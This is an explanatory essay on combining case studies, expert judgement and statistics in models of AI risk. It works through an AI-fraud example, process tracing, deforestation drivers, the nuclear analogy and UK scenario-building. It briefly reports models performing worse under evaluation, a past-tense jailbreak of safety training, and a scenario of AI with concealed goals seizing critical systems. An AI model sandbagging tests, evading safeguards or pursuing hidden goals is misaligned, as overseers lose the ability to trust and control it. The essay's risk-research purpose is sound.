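# Using social-science case studies and domain evidence in models of AI capability and risk

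## What is being combined, and why?

A model of AI capability or risk is a simplified account, usually with numbers, of what AI systems will be able to do or what harm may follow from their use. Governments, AI developers and researchers build such models to decide which dangers deserve attention and which precautions are worth taking. Tests of AI systems provide some of the evidence. Much of the rest concerns people and organisations, including how quickly they adopt a new tool, how criminals and regulators adapt to it, and what happened when something similar went wrong before. Modellers get this evidence from specialists in the relevant field and from social-science methods, especially the case study, a detailed investigation of one event, place, organisation or period that aims to show how an outcome came about.

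### An example: online fraud in 2030

One example is the question of how much AI will raise losses from online fraud by 2030. Fraud is convenient to study because the harm is already happening and the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tracks victims' reports of it through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The center's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. Victims filed 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

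A model that answers the question has to start with what AI can do, and there is experimental evidence on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

The model also needs to cover who uses the technology. Organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency investment scams that Americans fall for, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains. Whether such groups switch to AI depends partly on how much they would gain, which tests of a language model cannot settle. An operation that pays its workers little or nothing may gain less from automation than an honest call centre, or it may gain a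 great deal from fluent messages in languages its captives do not speak.

Losses also depend on how victims and institutions respond. Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has contacted people in the middle of cryptocurrency scams to warn them. The FBI says it has warned more than 8,000 people and prevented over $500 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. If police and banks become good enough at warning victims, losses could fall even as scams grow more convincing.

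Finally the model has to put a size on the harm, and to say what it is comparing that harm with. Modellers call the estimated harm without AI the *baseline risk*, and the change from the baseline that they attribute to AI the *uplift*. The FBI's $893 million is neither of these. Some of those victims would have lost their money to a human scammer anyway, and other people lost money to AI-assisted scams without noticing the AI. In its simplest form the calculation is

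expected yearly loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

and the uplift is the value of this product with AI minus its value without. Each of the three inputs is a *parameter*, a number that the model needs before it can give a result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate by half. Losses would triple. If banks then learned to stop two out of three of the transfers that would have gone through, losses would be back where they started.

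### Capability models, risk models, scenarios and forecasts

A capability model predicts what AI systems will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues report figures that can be used to build a small model of persuasion, a skill that matters to fraudsters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared 17 AI models and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training made a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. If training runs keep growing at their recent pace, the largest in 2030 will use roughly 3,000 times as much computing power as those of 2025. Together, the two trends imply a gain of about six percentage points, but this model does not include criminals, banks or money.

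*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. It builds on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, in which a risk consists of something that can happen, how likely it is, and what its consequences would be. On this view, a capability score can only be an input to a risk model. In the case of persuasion, Bengio and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and people have more to lose by changing their minds. A risk model has to include these conditions, because six extra points of persuasiveness in an experiment could mean many more successful scams or hardly any.

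The word *scenario* has two uses in this field. It can mean a coherent description of one possible future, such as a 2030 in which voice cloning is free and banks hold every large transfer for a day. It can also mean a chain of events within such a future, such as a scam from the first text message to the emptied account. A scenario in either sense doesn't need a probability, but a *forecast* does. An example is "there is a 30% chance that AI-related losses reported to the FBI will pass $5 billion in 2030", which can later be checked against events. With the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and note that experts disagree about which is most likely. They also include numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

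### Three sources of evidence

Regulators increasingly expect developers to assess the large-scale risks of their systems, but mostly have not said how. The European Union's code of practice, for instance, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. This gap prompted a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues wrote up in September 2026 as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The organisers wanted to give researchers a structured list of open questions, with enough explanation for policymakers to follow the debate, and did not try to answer the questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mixes the workshop discussion with its authors' later analysis, so a reader cannot always tell how many participants held a given view. It covers catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in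 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as some forms of loss of control over AI systems. It does not cover ordinary fraud, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect some of the questions about method to apply elsewhere, and their division of evidence into experimental, historical and expert fits fraud well.

Experiments include benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks), simulations, and trials with human participants. Their strength is that researchers can control the conditions, giving every system the same task to find out whether it has an ability at all. But a test result does not show how often people would use the ability in practice, or with what consequences. For example, cloned voices fooled listeners four times out of five in tests, but that is not the probability that a cloned voice on the telephone will get someone to send money.

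Historical evidence includes incident databases, crime statistics, intelligence reports and case studies. It records what people did and lost, which makes it the natural source for a baseline. Its weakness is that it depends on how events get recorded. This is clear in the FBI's figures when the AI-linked losses that iTnews lists are compared with the totals that IC3 publishes.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI-linked share |
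|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | about 7% |
| Business email compromise (impersonating a company's staff or suppliers) | $3 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | over $19 million | about 2% |

iTnews reads the low share for investment scams as a sign that most victims cannot recognise AI when criminals use it on them. That may be right. It is equally possible that most of these scams did not use AI, and complaint records cannot separate the two explanations. Trends are no easier to read. An FBI agent told WMAR's *You’re on a hit list* that total losses had doubled in three years, and added that some of the rise might be new reporting.

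To account for the many victims who never complain, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) multiplies reported losses by 7.1, which raises AI-linked losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) traces the multiplier to a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims had contacted federal authorities. Other studies put the reporting rate at 4 or 5%, which would make the multiplier 20 to 25 and the AI-linked losses roughly $18 billion to $22 billion. The same 22,364 complaints are therefore compatible with a figure under $1 billion and with one over $20 billion, even before any projection to 2030. The method also assumes that victims who don't complain lost as much on average as those who do, which seems doubtful, since people with larger losses have more reason to go to the FBI.

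Case studies are part of the historical evidence, but they serve a different purpose from the statistics. A complaint shows that a loss occurred and roughly what kind it was. WMAR reports that investigators who entered a scam compound in Cambodia found the fraudsters' playbook written on a whiteboard. Such a document can show the order of steps in a scam and where someone might interrupt it. Researchers cannot tell from one compound how many others work the same way, which is a problem of *external validity*, the degree to which a finding holds outside its original setting.

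Researchers use expert judgement where nobody has measured anything. They collect it through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists, which has a long record in fields from nuclear safety to the study of terrorism. Its great advantage is that it can address questions for which there are no statistics, as when researchers ask a fraud investigator about 2030. But good elicitation is slow and expensive, and experts have biases. Jackson and colleagues add that it depends on the other two sources, because specialists struggle to give informed answers without data to calibrate against. An expert panel therefore cannot fully make up for poor records. If its members base their view of the problem on the FBI's table, they will repeat the table's omissions and add their own confidence to the result.

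### Why benchmarks are not enough

Models of AI risk need records and experts, even though using test scores alone would take far fewer resources, because a system's performance in tests before its release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evaluation gap* and trace it to several causes.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to. A system can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and the question may already have been in its training data. Even a sound benchmark may miss what matters in use. In one experiment, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly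 changed. Testers also cannot anticipate everything. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

The gap affects defences as well as threats. Tools for detecting deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people) do about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the usual benchmarks. A modeller who used benchmark scores to predict a bank's detection rate would badly overstate the bank's ability to stop fraud.

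A fixed discount, such as halving every score, would correct for all this only if tests always erred in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues think that tests usually overstate practical usefulness, but they also describe models that can tell a test from real use, and experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since, so their account of what the systems cannot do is dated. Their argument about whether test results carry over to real use has aged less, because it does not depend on how high the results are. Nine months later, Jackson and colleagues still treat benchmarks as signs that an ability exists, but as poor guides to the likelihood or scale of harm.

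### Stories without numbers, numbers without stories

A risk model needs both a causal story and estimates, but Jackson and colleagues observe that different people often produce them in separate pieces of work. This is a background point in their paper, credited to earlier work, and not a finding of the workshop. Touzet and colleagues had made the same point the year before, but Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The point is easy to test against the fraud example, and it holds there.

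Estimates made without a scenario tend to be based on whatever data are available. For example, the FBI can count complaints that mention AI, so that count becomes the measure of "AI-enabled fraud", although it partly reflects how well victims can spot AI. The count doesn't show which step of a scam AI affected, so nobody can use it to work out what would happen if that step became cheaper or harder. Jackson and colleagues conclude that numbers of this kind do not give a coherent picture of the risk.

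A scenario without estimates has the opposite problem. The story of a grandmother who hears her grandson's cloned voice begging for bail money is vivid and true to real cases. Reported losses from scams using cloned voices of relatives in distress came to a little over $5 million in 2025, according to iTnews, while AI-linked investment scams cost more than a hundred times as much. Underreporting may distort that ratio, but it would have to be far greater for the voice scams to reverse it. An official with a fixed budget for prevention needs to know the ratio, which two equally well-told stories would not provide. Jackson and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, scenarios alone cannot support a defensible limit on acceptable risk.

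Several groups are now trying to join the two halves, among them Murray and colleagues (2025) with a six-step method for estimating harm. Whatever the method, the work moves from case to driver, scenario, parameter, global estimate and check. For fraud, the case might be one scam compound, or one bank's experience with cloned voices. Modellers compare cases to look for *drivers of change*, the factors that push a system towards a different future, such as the price of voice cloning or the rules on who refunds a victim. The *critical uncertainties* are the drivers that matter greatly and whose future nobody knows. Different combinations of them give different scenarios for 2030. Each scenario needs parameters for how many attempts are made, how often they succeed and how much each costs. Since most reports to IC3 come from Americans, modellers must then extend the result from one country to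 the world. For fraud, they can eventually check the estimate against the losses of later years, though that data has reporting problems. The catastrophes that the workshop focused on have not happened, so modellers of those risks can run only partial tests.

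## What can a case study tell a model of AI risk?

The playbook that investigators found on a whiteboard in a Cambodian scam compound is good evidence that fraudsters can run a scam from a script. It is weaker evidence of why the script works, and hardly any evidence of how much money it brings in. A modeller using such a case to learn about AI has to decide whether to carry over a possibility, a causal mechanism, a rate or a whole distribution of outcomes. Each needs more support than the one before.

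### What each kind of lesson requires

One well-documented case can establish that something is possible. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. He could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode as one of its historical cases. The episode shows that software can spread out of control without a malicious author. To conclude that the same is possible with AI agents, a modeller only has to check that the essential conditions still hold, such as networked machines with exploitable flaws and a program that can copy itself.

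A causal mechanism is an account of how one thing led to another. Applying one to AI requires evidence from the case that the steps happened as described, and an argument that the conditions behind those steps also hold for AI. The Morris worm exploited security weaknesses that dated from a time when the network served a small, trusted community. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers of advanced AI have more control over how they deploy their systems and can test them in isolation first, so the mechanism may only partly apply to AI.

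A rate is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Case studies seldom supply the second number. We can't learn from the Morris case how many other experimental programs went onto the early internet and did no harm. Incident records have a similar gap, which matters when modellers use them as baseline data.

A distribution of outcomes is more informative still, because it shows how often losses of each size occur. Estimating one takes many observations, and the rare extremes, which usually matter most in a risk model, take the longest to observe. A modeller who applies an older system's distribution to AI also has to assume that AI failures come in the same sizes and proportions. Modellers can easily confuse one kind of lesson with another, for instance by treating a vivid case, which shows that an outcome is possible, as if it showed how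 often that outcome occurs.

### Testing explanations within one case

Political scientists and historians use *process tracing* to find out whether a mechanism operated in a particular case. They set out rival explanations of the outcome, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces in documents, interviews and the order of events.

The slow regulation of cigarettes in the United States is a good example. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Yet the first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Officials may have held back because they thought the science was unsettled, or the tobacco companies may have known better and deliberately kept the question open. Public statements about uncertainty fit both explanations, so internal records are more useful.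 Bommasani and colleagues report that the companies' own research had confirmed the harm, and that one executive wrote "Doubt is our product", which is hard to explain as part of an honest scientific dispute.

Political scientists call this kind of clue a *smoking gun*, because finding it strongly supports an explanation but its absence would prove little. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If the companies caused the delay, they must have had some contact with the people writing the rules, so an investigator who searched thoroughly and found none would have to drop the explanation. The companies lobbied for the one-line warning and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The explanation therefore passes the test, but this does not show how many years of delay the lobbying caused.

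### Putting numbers on the clues

Two pairs of researchers have turned this reasoning into explicit probability. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), give step-by-step rules for weighing the clues in a single case. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, in *Mixing Methods* (2015), combine clues from a few closely studied cases with correlations across many others. Both use Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

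odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (chance of the clue if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the clue if it is false)

Suppose a scam compound's revenue rose sharply some years before language models existed, soon after its managers bought professionally written English scripts. The hypothesis is that fluent messages caused the rise. The rival explanation is that the compound had taken on more workers. An investigator initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.30, then finds that revenue rose only in the teams that received the scripts. The investigator judges this pattern four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The starting odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by four gives odds of about 1.71, which is a probability of about 0.63.

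That figure is about scripts. A model of AI-enabled fraud needs the probability that AI-written messages will raise takings in the same way. Suppose that this too started at 0.30, and that there is a 0.5 chance that the mechanism carries over to AI. It might not, for instance if people have learned to distrust polished messages from strangers. If the mechanism does not carry over and the case is otherwise uninformative, the modeller is left with the original 0.30. The result for AI is therefore

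(0.5 × 0.63) + (0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 0.47

Even if the investigator became certain about the scripts, this calculation would raise the probability for AI only to 0.65, because the starting guess would still carry half the weight. Beyond a certain point, then, a small experiment on whether AI-written messages work as the scripts did is more useful than another month in the archives.

Failing to find the clue is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the clue was to turn up. If the investigator had an 80% chance of finding it under the hypothesis and a 20% chance otherwise, failing to find it would cut the hypothesis's probability from 0.30 to about 0.10. If the chances were 4% and 1%, finding the clue would count just as much, because the ratio is still four to one, but failing to find it would cut the probability only to about 0.29. A case study that reports only the clues its author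 found leaves out the evidence from searches that found nothing.

The obvious weakness is that someone has to supply the numbers. With a ratio of two instead of four, the result for AI would be 0.38, and with a ratio of ten it would be 0.56. Fairfield and Charman warn that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research. They think the main benefit of writing down the ratios is that, when two scholars disagree about a case, it shows which clue they disagree about. Clues can also overlap. If two former managers credit the scripts but one heard the story from the other, multiplying by four twice would count the same evidence twice.

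Humphreys and Jacobs deal with part of the problem by learning from the data how much a clue should count. In their method, each case belongs to one of a few types, depending on whether the supposed cause produced the outcome, prevented it, or made no difference. Nobody can observe the type directly, but the clues and the correlations across cases are both evidence about it. If a clue thought to indicate an effect keeps appearing in cases where the correlations suggest there was none, the method gives that clue less weight.

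### Finding drivers in many cases

A single case can show that a driver operated once. To learn which drivers recur, researchers compare many cases. In an influential example, Geist and Lambin compared 152 cases of tropical deforestation. They set out the full comparison in *What Drives Tropical Deforestation?* (2001) and summarised it in *Proximate Causes and Underlying Driving Forces of Tropical Deforestation* (2002). Before this comparison, most of the evidence had come from cross-country statistics. Some researchers blamed a single cause, usually population growth or shifting cultivation (clearing a plot, farming it for a few years and moving on). Others thought the causes varied too much from place to place to form a pattern.

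Geist and Lambin took their cases from 95 articles in 40 scientific journals, covering areas from single villages to regions of several provinces. They coded two levels of cause. *Proximate causes* are the human activities that directly remove the forest, which they grouped into agricultural expansion, wood extraction and infrastructure building. *Underlying causes* are the forces behind those activities, which they grouped as economic, political and institutional, technological, cultural, or demographic. They also recorded whether the causes in a case acted alone, side by side, or in a chain, as when a new road brings in settlers who clear land for crops.

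The direct causes varied widely between continents. Each figure below is the share of cases in which a cause appeared, and most cases had several causes.

| Direct cause | All 152 cases | Asia (55) | Africa (19) | Latin America (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural expansion of any kind | 96% | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Cattle ranching | 46% | 6% | 16% | 82% |
| Roads and other infrastructure | 72% | 66% | 47% | 83% |
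| Commercial logging | 52% | 78% | 26% | 40% |
| Fuelwood collection | 28% | 33% | 53% | 18% |

Ranching would have been near the top of a list of the drivers of deforestation based only on Latin America, but missing from one based only on Asia. Forests News' *152 snapshots of disappearing forests* concluded that almost anyone's favourite explanation holds somewhere, and that no single set of policies would work everywhere.

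The underlying causes were more evenly spread. Economic factors appeared in 81% of cases, policies and institutions in 78%, technology in 70%, culture in 66% and population in 61%. Only 17 of the 152 cases had a single underlying cause, which was never population growth, while 54 had all five. In *Population and deforestation*, a later statement for an online seminar, Lambin and Geist said that high birth rates were not the primary driver at a local scale over a few decades, and stressed that each of those qualifications mattered. Population might still be decisive over a century, or through a distant city's demand for food.

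The finding that drivers work in combination may be the most useful one for a modeller. A model that simply added up a separate effect for each driver would misrepresent most of these cases, where a policy mattered because it opened a road, and the road mattered because crop prices were high. But the comparison does not show how much forest each driver destroyed. A village counts as much as a region of several provinces, so a cause that appears in 81% of the cases need not account for 81% of the loss. Geist and Lambin sometimes blur this distinction themselves. They contrast their finding that loggers followed by farmers explain 10% of cases with an older estimate that the same pair accounted for 80% of forest conversion, although the older figure is a share of forest, not of cases.

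### How the choice of cases biases the answer

Geist and Lambin included only cases in which forest had shrunk. That was reasonable for a study of how deforestation happens, but it left them no surviving forests for comparison. If markets were also growing in most places where forests survived, finding market growth where forests shrank would not be evidence that it caused the loss. Counts like these can produce a good list of candidate drivers, but finding out which ones make a difference requires cases in which the outcome did not occur.

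Other biases come from what researchers choose to study and publish. Geist and Lambin compared each continent's share of their cases with its share of forest loss. Over the decades that the average case covered, Latin America had 51% of the cases and about 38% of the loss, while Asia had 36% of the cases and 54% of the loss. They judged the bias in that period limited, though it looks larger from these figures. They also suspected that logging companies were under-represented, because it is easier to get information from farmers.

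The causes that a case study reported also varied with its author's training. Political scientists always included policies and institutions among the causes, while ecologists tended to report only one or two causes and to overlook population and technology. Geist and Lambin call the political scientists' pattern an "obvious bias", although elsewhere in the same report they describe author bias as minimal. It is not clear how much of the difference came from what the researchers looked for and how much from the places they chose. A later review, *Drivers of tropical deforestation*, found that studies using different methods still reached varying and sometimes conflicting results about the drivers.

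*Qualitative comparative analysis*, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, is a more formal way to study combinations of conditions. The researcher records whether each condition was present and whether the outcome occurred in each case, and lists every combination of conditions in a table. The researcher then uses logical rules to remove the conditions that make no difference. If banks of every size lost heavily to voice-cloning scams wherever they allowed instant transfers without calling back to confirm them, the method would drop size from the explanation. It can also find several combinations that lead to the same outcome, which an average effect would hide.

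The method needs cases both with and without the outcome, so Geist and Lambin's collection would not be enough for it. It also needs varied cases. Five conditions, each either present or absent, make 32 possible combinations. Geist and Lambin's 152 cases covered only 22 of the possible combinations of their five underlying causes, and six of those 22 had only one case each. With a dozen cases, most combinations would have no cases, and the researcher would have to fill the gaps with assumptions.

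### From history to AI

The AI catastrophes that most concern modellers have not happened, so researchers have no collection of cases like Geist and Lambin's and use cases from other technologies instead.

In their work for California, Bommasani and colleagues chose three main histories: the security of the early internet, the tobacco industry, and the energy industry's knowledge of climate change. They looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and worked from documents of the time as well as later scholarship. From the internet they concluded that early design choices are hard to undo. In the tobacco and energy industries, companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they admitted. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues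 therefore recommend that AI developers disclose more about risks and that independent experts check their claims.

Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 submissions on their published draft. Some commenters objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were, because they already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their systems. This is a fair point about motives, and Bommasani and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the motives are the same. But the mechanism they describe can operate whatever a company's motives, as long as the company knows more than the public about a risk and loses money if the risk becomes known. Voluntary publication reduces this difference in knowledge but does not remove it. In 2024, the major developers averaged 31% on an index of transparency about their measures against risk, and 15% on the effects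 of their models in use.

The one-sided choice of cases is a bigger problem, and other commenters wanted to see more policy failures. In all three main histories, experts gave early warnings, the response was slow or weak, and the warnings proved right. The report adds three short examples of regulation that worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts), but no detailed case of a warning that proved false or an early rule that did more harm than good. Readers can learn from it how a justified warning gets ignored, but not how often early warnings are justified, which a government needs to know when it decides how readily to act on one.

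### Does an analogy have to match?

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power are the most popular comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The works cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

The standard objection to using nuclear weapons as a case study is that AI differs too much from them. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a single kind of military device. Software is easy to copy and hide, but inspectors can detect fissile material. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. There is also no agreement about the dangers of AI comparable to the certainty about the bomb's power after Hiroshima.

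Hatz accepts these differences but replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts. For example, some researchers have adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether rival states might keep each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. An analogy can also serve as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Proposals that would lock in one country's lead in AI could meet the same response. Finally, an analogy can widen the range of options that people take seriously, since governments once discussed handing a decisive technology to an international body.

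The objection applies to some of these uses more than others. A concept can come from a case that has little in common with AI, because a researcher can adapt it and see whether it fits. A precedent for a bold proposal only has to show that something is possible, and one case is enough for that. But a warning is a claim about a mechanism, so the differences between the case and AI matter, though they can strengthen the lesson as well as weaken it. Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, one of the works in the review, found that Soviet spies obtained the project's secrets despite wartime security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not assume secrecy will keep rivals far behind and leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. AI companies probably leak more than a wartime laboratory, which makes the warning stronger. In arms control, the difference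 weakens the lesson. Computer chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, so the record of nuclear inspections probably overstates what inspectors could do for AI.

A list of differences therefore settles little until someone says which step of the mechanism each one affects, and in which direction. Choosing a comparison that suits the question also helps. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses nuclear technology to think about catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution for work and productivity, and the history of computing for how new tools spread. Makrehchi argues for these pairings but does not test them. Still, they avoid the mistake of using one history to answer every question.

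Hatz's review is limited evidence that the analogy is useful. It included only works that engage with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, and a scholar who found no lessons in that history would be less likely to write one. Hatz also catalogues how these writers use the analogy but does not test whether their lessons are correct. Several of the writers acknowledge that such lessons are hard to test, because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

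### Borrowing a whole distribution

None of the uses that Hatz describes produces a number, but Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing entire distributions. The modeller divides a process into stages and describes the losses or delays at each stage with a distribution taken from past data. Where AI takes over a stage and nobody yet has data on how the AI fails, the modeller substitutes a *lookalike distribution* from a comparable technology.

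Perrier describes two ways to build one. A modeller can start with data on the older process, use them unchanged for AI, and refit the distribution as results from the AI system come in, testing each time whether its shape is still right. Alternatively, the modeller can take data on conventional automation and add a small chance of something much worse:

AI distribution = (1 − ε) × distribution for conventional automation + ε × distribution of extreme failures

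Here ε is the probability of an extreme failure, and experts have to estimate it until there are enough data.

Perrier illustrates the method with a hypothetical delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In the example, AI cuts the average picking time from 10 units to 8 but adds a 2% chance of a very long delay. Perrier ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and compared the business with no AI, with AI in the warehouse only, and with AI at every stage. One version of the model used a *copula*, a mathematical function that makes the results of different stages rise and fall together. The other used a *Markov chain*, in which each stage is working, partly failing or badly failing, with fixed probabilities of moving between those states.

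| Total cost or time, in arbitrary units | No AI | AI in the warehouse | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula version: average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula version: average of the worst 5% of runs | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain version: average | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain version: average of the worst 5% of runs | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that adopting AI typically improves the average but makes rare, severe failures worse. Only one of the four comparisons, the copula version with AI at every stage, fits that description. With AI in the warehouse alone, the copula version improves on both measures, and in the Markov chain version AI makes both worse. More importantly, Perrier assumed that AI would sometimes fail badly and chose how often, so the simulation cannot be evidence that it does. It can show what would follow for the whole business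 if the assumption were true, which helps a manager who wants to know how much a 2% chance of disaster matters.

Refitting the distribution as data arrive would eventually replace the assumptions, some much sooner than others. A few weeks of records would show whether average picking times had fallen, but the 2% figure would take much longer to check. If the warehouse ran for 150 days without an extreme delay, the manager could only just reject that figure by the usual statistical standard, and would still have no data on how long such a delay lasts.

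## How are drivers of change combined into a few coherent scenarios?

Comparing cases gives a modeller a list of drivers, which must then be combined into descriptions of possible futures. Each driver can have more than one outcome, and drivers affect one another. If ten drivers each have two possible outcomes, there are 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone could write up or use to test a policy. Scenario builders usually want four or five scenarios, so they need a defensible way of discarding the rest.

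### Choosing the critical uncertainties

Researchers usually start with *driver mapping*. They collect candidate drivers from case studies, published research and expert workshops, merge those that overlap, and note which drivers influence which others. They then separate the critical uncertainties from the important drivers that are fairly predictable, and include the predictable ones in every scenario as background. In the fraud example, the falling price of voice cloning would probably be background, while the scenarios should differ on whether banks or customers bear the losses.

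In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined drivers of change in AI into scenarios, with contributions from more than 70 experts. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team began with 27 uncertainties from desk research and workshops, and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Four other drivers were more predictable, so the team assumed them in every scenario. It assumed that advanced models would keep improving for the next few years, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services would build in machine learning.

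Grouping drivers makes the task manageable, but it builds in assumptions about which ones move together. For each heading, GO-Science defined an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The "higher use" end of one axis combined AI that was part of daily life with a public that felt positive about it, while the "lower use" end combined few attractive products with negative feelings. The axis left out the possibility that the public would resent AI but meet it everywhere. Yet in one of the finished scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses deploy AI widely and face a strong public backlash. GO-Science evidently had to undo the grouping to write it. It acknowledges that the two-ended axes were unrealistically simple, and says the team used them to narrow the options before restoring the detail.

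### Ruling out combinations

Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team narrowed these down using *general morphological analysis*, in which analysts compare the drivers' possible states two at a time and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

Judging pairs of outcomes takes much less work than judging whole futures. Five two-ended axes give only 40 pairs, and each pair that fails removes eight combinations. If the experts had decided that heavy use of AI could not go with severe disruption of global supply chains, they would have ruled out all eight combinations containing that pair, whatever happened on the other three axes.

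The tests left 13 of the 32 combinations. Experts then voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, which produced the final five. Besides "AI Disrupts the Workforce", these were:

- "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse
- "AI 'Wild West'", with many moderately capable systems in many hands, including those of authoritarian states
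- "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully
- "AI Disappoints", with slower progress than many people expected

The coherence test removed 19 combinations that someone judged implausible or incoherent. The methods chapter gives the totals but not the pairs that failed, so an outsider cannot check those judgements. The vote removed eight more combinations, which were coherent and may have been just as likely as the winners. GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely benign future and any new action by the UK government, because officials were going to use the scenarios to test policies. These choices were sensible for a stress test, but they mean that the number of bad futures in the set is no evidence that the future will be bad.

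Testing drivers in pairs forces an analyst to either ban or allow each pair, although many pairs are merely awkward and a third driver might determine whether they are plausible. Pairwise testing can also miss a combination that is implausible as a whole even though every pair in it looks acceptable.

### Six axes and a missing future

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set using broadly the same method. Its axes are now six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. There are six because the team split labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment.

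Each axis runs from 1 to 5. The endpoints mark the limits of what the team considered plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Six axes with five positions each allow 15,625 combinations, from which the team developed five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI capability in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few job losses, and defences that mostly keep pace with attacks |
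| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Openly available models nearly match closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and allies agree on safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems |

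With the finer scales, two scenarios can have the same level of technology and still differ. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 on distribution and 4 on security, while Open Frontier scores 5 and 2. In Open Frontier, access to good models changes the risk more than the best model's abilities do.

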